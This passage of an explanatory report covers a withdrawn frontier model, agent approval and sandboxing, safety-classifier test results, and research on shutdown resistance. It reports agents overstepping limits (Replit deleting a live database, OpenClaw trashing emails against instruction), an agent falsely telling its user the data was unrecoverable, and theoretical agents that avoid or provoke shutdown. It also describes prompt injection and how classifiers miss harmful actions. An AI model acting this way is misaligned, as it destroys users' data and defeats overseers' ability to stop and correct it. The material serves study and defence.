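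Later tests support Anthropic on the narrow question of what the bypass had produced. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned that Amazon's researchers also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tested could write that code too, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask.

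These results don't fully answer the government's argument. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what the researchers had extracted, while officials also worried about what others might extract with the same bypass. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. The government's case would have been much stronger if it had shown that the bypass produced something only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, and officials published no evidence that it did.

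The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the use of export law plausible but points out that customers using a model over the internet never receive its weights. Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to change that. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users, an odd choice for an order that covered every foreigner. At a July hearing reported by S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order before it was issued, and that the law didn't require them to.

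### Conditions for resuming

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o without anyone's permission, but Anthropic had to satisfy the government, and at first it was unclear what would be enough. Sacks wanted the company to fix the bypass. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement.

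Negotiations resumed, and Fortune (2026) reported that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed their security concerns. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique but caused more false alarms during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

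Access then returned in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The public | A small group of vetted partners |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| July 1 | The public, on Anthropic's own services first | US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

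Mythos 5 had fewer filters than Fable 5 but returned first, because the government could check who was using it. When the government cleared Mythos 5 for the organisations on its list, Fable 5 still needed approval from the Pentagon and the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Besides the new classifier, the government obtained Anthropic's agreement to work with officials on protocols for these and future models and to tell them about malicious activity, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

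To make future disputes easier to settle, Anthropic started drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each bypass on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. The draft doesn't set a score at which a company should withdraw a model, so two parties could agree on a bypass's severity and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. Laws offer little help, since Perez found that rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how a stopped system may start again.

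OpenAI instead accepted a delay before launch. At the government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 to a limited group on June 26 before releasing it generally on July 9. It said such a process shouldn't become the norm because it kept good tools from the people who needed them. Still, nobody had yet built their work around GPT-5.6, so the restriction did less damage than withdrawing the model later would have.

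### What customers lost

Axios reported that when Fable 5 was withdrawn, developers' automated work stopped partway through and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers could fall back on Opus 4.8, which was weaker. Even customers with a suitable replacement had to work out what the stopped agent had finished and whether the new model would follow the same instructions equally well.

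The effects reached well beyond the US. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that a foreign government had switched the model off while researchers were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were piloting it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a lawyer who advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, as they do for other business interruptions. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly.

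Some of this damage occurred because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. If it could have, American customers could have kept working during the dispute. Customers abroad would still have lost access, and Anthropic would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people. Rozenshtein adds that controls on a model's weights could shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem.

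### Why published weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI and Anthropic could act within days or hours because every request went through servers running their models. OpenAI changed which version of GPT-4o handled requests, and Anthropic stopped serving Fable 5. Customers had no copy of either model to use instead.

A company that publishes its weights gives up that control, since downloaded copies work without contact with the developer. If someone later finds a fault, the developer can delete the original file and warn users, and websites that host the model can remove it, which would stop many casual users. But people who already have copies can share them or release altered versions under another name. A government can order companies it knows about to stop, but it would have to find the other copies first, and many may be in countries where it has no authority.

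After the withdrawal on June 12, the French politician Bruno Retailleau warned that a nation relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Published weights give customers some protection against this. A hospital running a published model on its own computers wouldn't have lost it that day, but it would have to notice faults and install corrections itself. If OpenAI had published the sycophantic GPT-4o, each organisation running it would have had to decide whether to replace it, and some might have kept it because their users liked it.

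Published weights also limit what withdrawing another developer's model can achieve. The cybersecurity experts who wrote to the administration estimated that Chinese models with published weights were only months behind the best American ones. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the results in Amazon's report, comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes weights. Withdrawing Fable 5 could keep its stronger abilities from attackers for a while, but it couldn't remove the models they already had on their own computers.

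Developers who intend to publish a model's weights have to stage the release first. They can offer the model through their own servers for several months, correct the faults that users and testers find, and only then release the weights.

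## Approving, interrupting and stopping software agents

Withdrawing a model halts every customer's agents that run on it. Far more often, a single agent goes wrong on one person's computer, and that person has to notice and step in. Whether they succeed depends on when the software lets them intervene and whether the agent can continue anyway.

### The agent's loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the task and a record of everything done so far, then proposes an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record. These steps repeat until the model produces a final answer or something else stops the loop.

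Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, lets users intervene at several points, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues describe in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). Users can edit the agent's plan before it runs. Once the agent is working, they must approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it. They can also take over the browser, do a step by hand and give control back.

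Other interventions take place while an agent is running. A pause blocks the next action but doesn't stop a command that is already running. A correction is a new message that the model receives at its next step, so it only works if the model follows it. Termination ends the program and doesn't depend on the model. In a review of agent safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM scheme that first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down permanently only in critical cases.

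### Approving almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could originally read files freely but had to ask the user before changing one or running most commands. People who see dozens of these requests a day tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

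Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test reviewers directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve it.

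The testers' own files were not at risk, and people protecting their own work may do better. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and low stakes don't explain that drop because the stakes didn't change during the session.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

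People pay more attention to plans, and users reject 39% of those that Claude Code presents. Users judge a plan by their preferences as well as its safety, so many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. Still, they show that people will object when a decision is worth thinking about.

### Sandboxing: limits that need no approval

An agent can ask for fewer approvals if developers restrict what it can do. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files only inside its working folder and can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts. Claude Code asks the user for permission only when it needs to go beyond these limits. In Anthropic's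 internal use, sandboxing cut permission requests by 84%.

The limits on file access and internet access depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted internet access could send out any passwords or keys it found on the computer, and an agent that could change any file could break out of the sandbox and then reach the internet. Both limits matter most under prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page.

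When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's login details for the code repository stay outside the sandbox, so an attacker who took over the agent would not find them there. The agent sends its changes to an intermediary program, which checks where they are going before adding the real login details.

A sandbox can't distinguish wanted from unwanted deletions in the working folder. Data can also leave through an approved address, such as a site that accepts uploads. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led Anthropic to revise its designs. Sandboxes also take work to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

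### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks an agent's actions on the user's behalf. It doesn't check file reads and searches, because they change nothing. It also doesn't check edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. It checks nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites.

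The approval check receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive but false one, such as "the user implicitly approved this", can't sway the decision. It also removes the results that tools return, because prompt injections arrive through them. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

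Like the newer filters around Claude, the classifier works in two steps. The first is a quick check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested the design on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
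| 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but also let through more harmful actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to clean up proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

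A false alarm does little harm because a block doesn't end the session. The software gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent usually finds a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the program. Cursor, a rival programming tool, has a similar classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Only about 7% of Cursor's chats in this mode interrupt the user at all.

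The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved and missed 6 that a tester had refused. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. This evidence is weaker than the test results because users chose the mode themselves and may have given Claude different work in each.

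Outside firms also attacked the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. The classifier contributed little to that result, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest models even with permission checks switched off.

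BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test that gave a less favourable result. It used 128 scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky its surroundings were. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that went too far (81%) and blocked about 20% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses were file edits of a kind that never reaches the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70% among actions that do reach it.

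These results could both be right if the classifier is good at recognising commands that would be dangerous almost anywhere but much worse at judging how far a user's permission extends. The testers' commands were obviously dangerous, while the 128 scenarios depended on what an instruction allowed. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

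### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Before that change, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

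Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these pauses it offered the user a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Some of the questions may have been unnecessary, and the software doesn't record questions Claude should have asked but didn't.

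Anthropic interprets the two trends as people moving from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The results on approval fatigue support this view. A reviewer who catches one dangerous command in seven adds little protection, and an experienced programmer who watches for trouble may well add more. Anthropic therefore argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action.

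The Decoder read the same data more sceptically, noting that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Even at the higher rate, 91% of turns pass without an interruption. The longest turns also nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. One interruption covers less of the work when a turn contains more actions. Many interruptions aren't about safety. About 32% supplied missing context or corrected Claude, 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others came from people who already had what they needed.

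Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily. Ten often watched their agents to catch errors, and one stopped a run after noticing the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But watching felt like wasted time, and most found the agent's running log hard to follow. Eleven switched to other work while they waited and then had trouble picking up where they had left off. The researchers built a side chat that points out decisions the agent has made without asking. In a trial with 16 people, it helped them notice gaps in their instructions but also added to their mental workload.

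Interrupting an agent can be better oversight than approving its actions beforehand when the user is watching and can undo the agent's work. A programmer who stops an agent after a bad edit can restore the old file and lose only a few minutes. An interruption usually comes too late to stop a payment or a permanent deletion, so approval beforehand is the more reliable way to prevent them.

Software agents could ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that these made up 0.8% of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, which would mean about one request for every 125 actions. Anthropic used Claude to make the estimate, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so an agent that handles money would have to ask far more often. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear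 reviewers down with approval requests or give them harmless-looking summaries. They also report that OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, requires users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email.

### Finding the mistake

People have to notice an agent's mistakes before they can correct them. In the first of three studies with Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run several tasks at once. Participants could edit the agent's plans, take over the browser and read a full log with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and guessed it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Participants did better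 on the simpler task of putting a pizza in an online basket, where only one of nine attempts failed.

In the second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's final answer was correct, using three kinds of summary. When the answer was wrong, they noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is only suggestive. The participants' explanations are more informative, and they show that several people accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked reasonable, even though it had carried out one step badly.

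The researchers then linked the checklist to the detailed log and compared this display with the ordinary one in a test with 12 new participants. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, a difference too small to mean much in a group of this size. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. But those who missed an error were more confident in their mistaken judgement with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6.

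The checklist relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, and the researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. This resembles automation bias, but the reassurance came from a tool designed to help people find errors.

### Two agents that ignored an instruction

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin was building an application with the agent, which writes and runs code. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and a freeze on changes was in force. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the database held records on more than 1,200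 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin then asked the agent what had happened, and it replied that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). A model can produce such an explanation without access to the real cause, so the reply is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent also claimed that nobody could recover the data. However, The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that also reverses database changes, and Dhaka Stream reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups. A user who believes such a claim from an agent may never try a rollback that would have worked.

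Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and messaged from her phone. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". It worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she connected it to her much larger main one.

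A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. This is called compaction. Yue believes that the size of her inbox triggered compaction and that the summary left out her instruction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*.

The agent began deleting emails. Screenshots transcribed by the programmer Willison (2026) show Yue asking what it is doing while it keeps running commands. One command includes a note about trashing everything older than February 15 that isn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended all of its processes. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent afterwards admitted breaking her rule and promised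 not to do so again. That promise was only text in the conversation, so a later compaction could remove it as well.

According to 3DTested, readers told Yue that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" message as a built-in command. If they were right, it acts directly on the program, while a longer request to stop goes to the model like any other message. A user whose emails are disappearing is unlikely to know this.

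An instruction in a conversation works only if the model follows it. The instruction is one part of a long text, and the model may give more weight to the task, to a hidden instruction in an email, or to a summary that omits the rule. Limits on access don't depend on the model's compliance. If Yue had given OpenClaw permission to read and label emails but not to delete them, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, whether or not the conversation had been compacted. Lemkin's agent evidently still had working access to the live database during the freeze, since otherwise the deletion would have failed.

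Bengio and colleagues note that Singapore's guidance on OpenClaw recommends running the kill switch on separate infrastructure that the agent can't alter. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a broader version, in which developers write down what each agent may do and separate software enforces it. These controls are less precise than instructions. A mail service can block all deletions, but it can't enforce a rule such as "delete only what I would consider junk". Users still need instructions for that kind of judgement, and external controls to limit the damage if the agent ignores them.

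### Stopping halfway through 200 payments

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay 200 supplier invoices. The agent processes 140 itself and hands 60 to a helper agent, which runs its own loop. At 10:40 a clerk notices a payment to an unfamiliar bank account and presses stop.

| State at 10:40 | Main agent | Helper agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank has confirmed payment | 88 | 12 | 100 |
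| Request sent, no reply yet | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Not started | 49 | 47 | 96 |
| All invoices | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The stop button ends the main agent's loop. If it doesn't also stop the helper, which pays four invoices a minute, the helper will pay the remaining 47 in about 12 minutes. The company therefore needs a list of every helper and background task the agent has started, and a way to stop them all at once.

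Stopping the agents doesn't reverse the 100 confirmed payments. The bank may be able to cancel any it has scheduled for later. For the others, the company has to ask the bank to recall the money or the recipient to return it, and a fraudster won't cooperate. Most of the payments may be correct, so the clerk first has to compare each account with the supplier's details in a source the agents couldn't change.

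Somebody has to check each of the four unanswered requests with the bank, which may have paid them, rejected them or never received them. If the company sends them again, it may pay some suppliers twice, and if it assumes that they went through, some suppliers may get nothing. Payment systems can make resending safer by attaching a unique reference to every invoice and rejecting any second request with the same reference.

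The agents' credentials may still work after the programs have ended. Documentation from Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, says an administrator must disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server, which issues temporary digital passes called access tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but it can keep using its existing ones until they expire or the administrator revokes them. If the agent received a one-hour token at 10:15, any program with a copy could go on making payments until 11:15, 35 minutes after the stop.

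Okta calls this procedure a kill switch, but an administrator has to carry it out by hand. Suspicious behaviour doesn't trigger it, so a company that wants to react quickly needs its own monitoring alerts and a written procedure for staff. If the steps take ten minutes, the helper can make another 40 payments in that time. Asking the bank to block payments from the account would be quicker, and it works against both agents and any leftover token, but it may also hold up wages or other legitimate payments.

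To resume or reverse the work, the company needs a record of each invoice's amount, the bank account paid, the unique reference, the time of the request, the bank's reply, the agent that sent the request and anyone who approved it. Software outside the agents should keep this record, because an agent's own account might be incomplete after compaction, or wrong, as the Replit agent's claim about recovery was. Bengio and colleagues recommend preserving audit evidence when an organisation retires an agent, which also makes sense after an emergency stop.

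The 96 remaining suppliers still need to be paid. Restarting the agent from its old conversation could bring back whatever misled it, such as an email with false bank details. The company could instead start a new run with a list of unpaid invoices that a person has checked, or have staff make the payments.

The company could also have limited the damage in advance. Some developers want to group an agent's actions into bundles that people can undo together, but this works better for files than for money that has already left the account. The company could instead have set its payment system to stop after every 20 payments until a person had checked them and released the next batch. The clerk would then have had at most 20 doubtful payments to trace instead of 104.

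## Whether a model will accept being switched off

Summer Yue's email agent kept deleting emails after a summary had apparently dropped her instruction to wait. Long before such agents existed, researchers worried that an agent might keep going for a different reason. An agent that picks whichever action best achieves its goal may avoid being stopped, because it can't achieve anything once it has been. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." To behave this way, an agent needs only a goal and the ability to predict that a stop would get in the way, not a survival instinct.

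Thorstad (2026) says in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the argument has a gap. Staying on helps with many goals taken one at a time, but an agent may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people ask of it. Whether it avoids being stopped then depends on which goals it has and how much weight it gives each.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the question as a game between a robot and a person. The robot must decide whether to take a particular action, such as booking a hotel. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person approve it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

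Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows whether the action is good will approve it if it is and block it if it isn't, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

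Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring to them is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, even if it is very confident of one outcome.

People make mistakes, though. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *p*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*. This is 5 when *p* is 0.1, and it is better than acting at once as long as *p* is below 0.4. When *p* is 0.5, the person's choice is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1. The robot would then have a reason to disable the switch, just as it would if lightning kept triggering the switch.

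The limit of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely good than bad, deferring is better only if the person's error rate is below that probability. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good will defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

Sometimes a model is right not to accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't be able to switch the car off. Related work by Milli and others, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises, found that when people err, a robot that infers what they really prefer can serve them better than one that follows orders literally. But a robot that overestimates its own judgement will also override people who are right.

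Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick out a useful action to propose. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the robot defer more readily but reduced its value to the person. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

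### What the game leaves out

In the game, the robot loses nothing by asking, makes one decision, and can learn what the person wants only from the person's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn this another way, it might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Even rare errors can remove the incentive to defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a robot can book a hotel for Alice at once or ask her first. The hotel's value to her is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answers always match her preferences, and 40.5 − 41*e* if they are misleading with probability *e*. Asking is therefore worse than booking at once if the error rate is above about 1.2%. This threshold is low because the robot is 90%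 sure that Alice will like the hotel and the worst outcome is mild.

Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the game. The game appealed to designers because they wouldn't have to specify human values exactly, since a robot with the wrong idea of those values would let people correct it. But if people can err, whether the robot defers depends on its starting beliefs about their values, which may be just as hard to get right.

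*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) raises a second objection by letting the robot know things that the person doesn't. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know this, but it knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

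| Value of running the code | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without saying which code it has, the person should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So it can be best for an assistant to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and shares its interests.

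The assistant could fix this by telling the person which code it has. The person could then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues proved that when an assistant can pass on only part of what it knows, more communication sometimes leads it to defer less. Giving the person more information can have the same effect.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of a robot with a 10% chance of having a sign error that makes a harmful action look good to it. The robot has no uncertainty about this, though it does about other things, so an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. In 5% of cases it causes harm worth −50, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, while the most anyone can gain is 2. If programmers build the robot to always obey the order, the human's expected gain is 0.9.

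Carey concluded that the theorem is no substitute for a working off switch. One small shutdown module is easier to verify than everything a robot believes and values, and so are stop controls outside the model. But even a built-in shutdown rule fails if the robot can avoid situations where the order takes effect.

### How interruptions distort learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions even if it doesn't understand its off switch at the start. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important task. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, the operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent walking, carrying boxes earns 0.5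 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot updates its estimates. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, store an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate for the action just taken towards a target. The target is the reward *r* plus *γ* times the estimated value of the next action, where the factor *γ* gives later rewards less weight.

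- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* × (the value of the best next action).
- Sarsa uses *r* + *γ* × (the value of the next action that the agent really takes).

If the operator forces a shutdown, Sarsa includes the shutdown in its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning still uses the value of carrying the box, because that was the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under standard conditions, Q-learning ends up with the behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. Sarsa doesn't, but a small change to its update fixes this by using the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the operator forced.

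The proof requires that the button sometimes have no effect early in training, with its reliability rising towards 100% over time. If interruptions always succeeded, the agent might never explore some situations enough to learn about them. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, with its adjustable constant at the maximum, a press would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps.

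Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designers had already specified the right reward. They left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without a table of values. Most of the reinforcement learning that developers use on language models is of this kind, so the result gives little assurance about current chatbots. Their method also produces an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, which is unhelpful before a scheduled shutdown, when the agent should leave its work in good order.

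### Usefulness against indifference

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so hinders their other goals.

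Suppose an agent values continuing at 10 and shutting down at 4, and someone will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected value is 7. If it can lower the probability to 0.1, its expected value rises to 9.4, so it would give up anything worth less than 2.4 to do this. If it valued shutting down more than continuing, it would try to get someone to press the button.

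Designers could try to compensate the agent for shutting down so that it values shutting down and continuing to run exactly equally. Carey tested a simple version of this and found it brittle, because the agent avoids the shutdown button if doing so brings even a trivial benefit, such as freeing up some computing resources.

Perez summarises a trade-off in which the properties that make an agent useful can also strengthen its reason to interfere with being switched off. A useful agent distinguishes finely between better and worse outcomes, so it will rarely be neutral between running and stopping. It is also patient, meaning that it accepts losses now for gains later, and this can include spending effort to protect its future running time.

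One reply is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone who has no preference between a career in medicine and one in music may still have none if the music job pays £10 more. If they had valued the two exactly equally, the extra £10 would have made them prefer music. Thornley's later proposal uses incomplete preferences of this kind. The agent has preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths. It works as well as it can for however long it runs, but the prospect of more work later gives it no reason to sacrifice anything for extra time.

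Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose the available run lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each. But if a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100, while the neutral agent takes each half the time and averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that this loss can grow without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, which he thinks the existing arguments don't establish.

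Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of the shutdown request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down gives an agent evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction about disaster. It helps designers less, because they would still have to train the agent to care about those wishes reliably.

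Another approach is to rank the agent's goals. If disobeying a shutdown order carries a fixed penalty, a large enough reward for the task will outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) therefore gives the order absolute priority over the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a similar design, with several separate rewards in a fixed order, and proves that no single reward can meet all the usual shutdown requirements in every setting. An agent with this ranking will obey even when halting is dangerous. Perez notes that the approach works only if the surrounding equipment can bring the system to a safe state.

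### What developers ask of their models

Developers write down how they want a language model to behave and train it towards that description, rather than programming it with a table of values or a ranked list of rewards.

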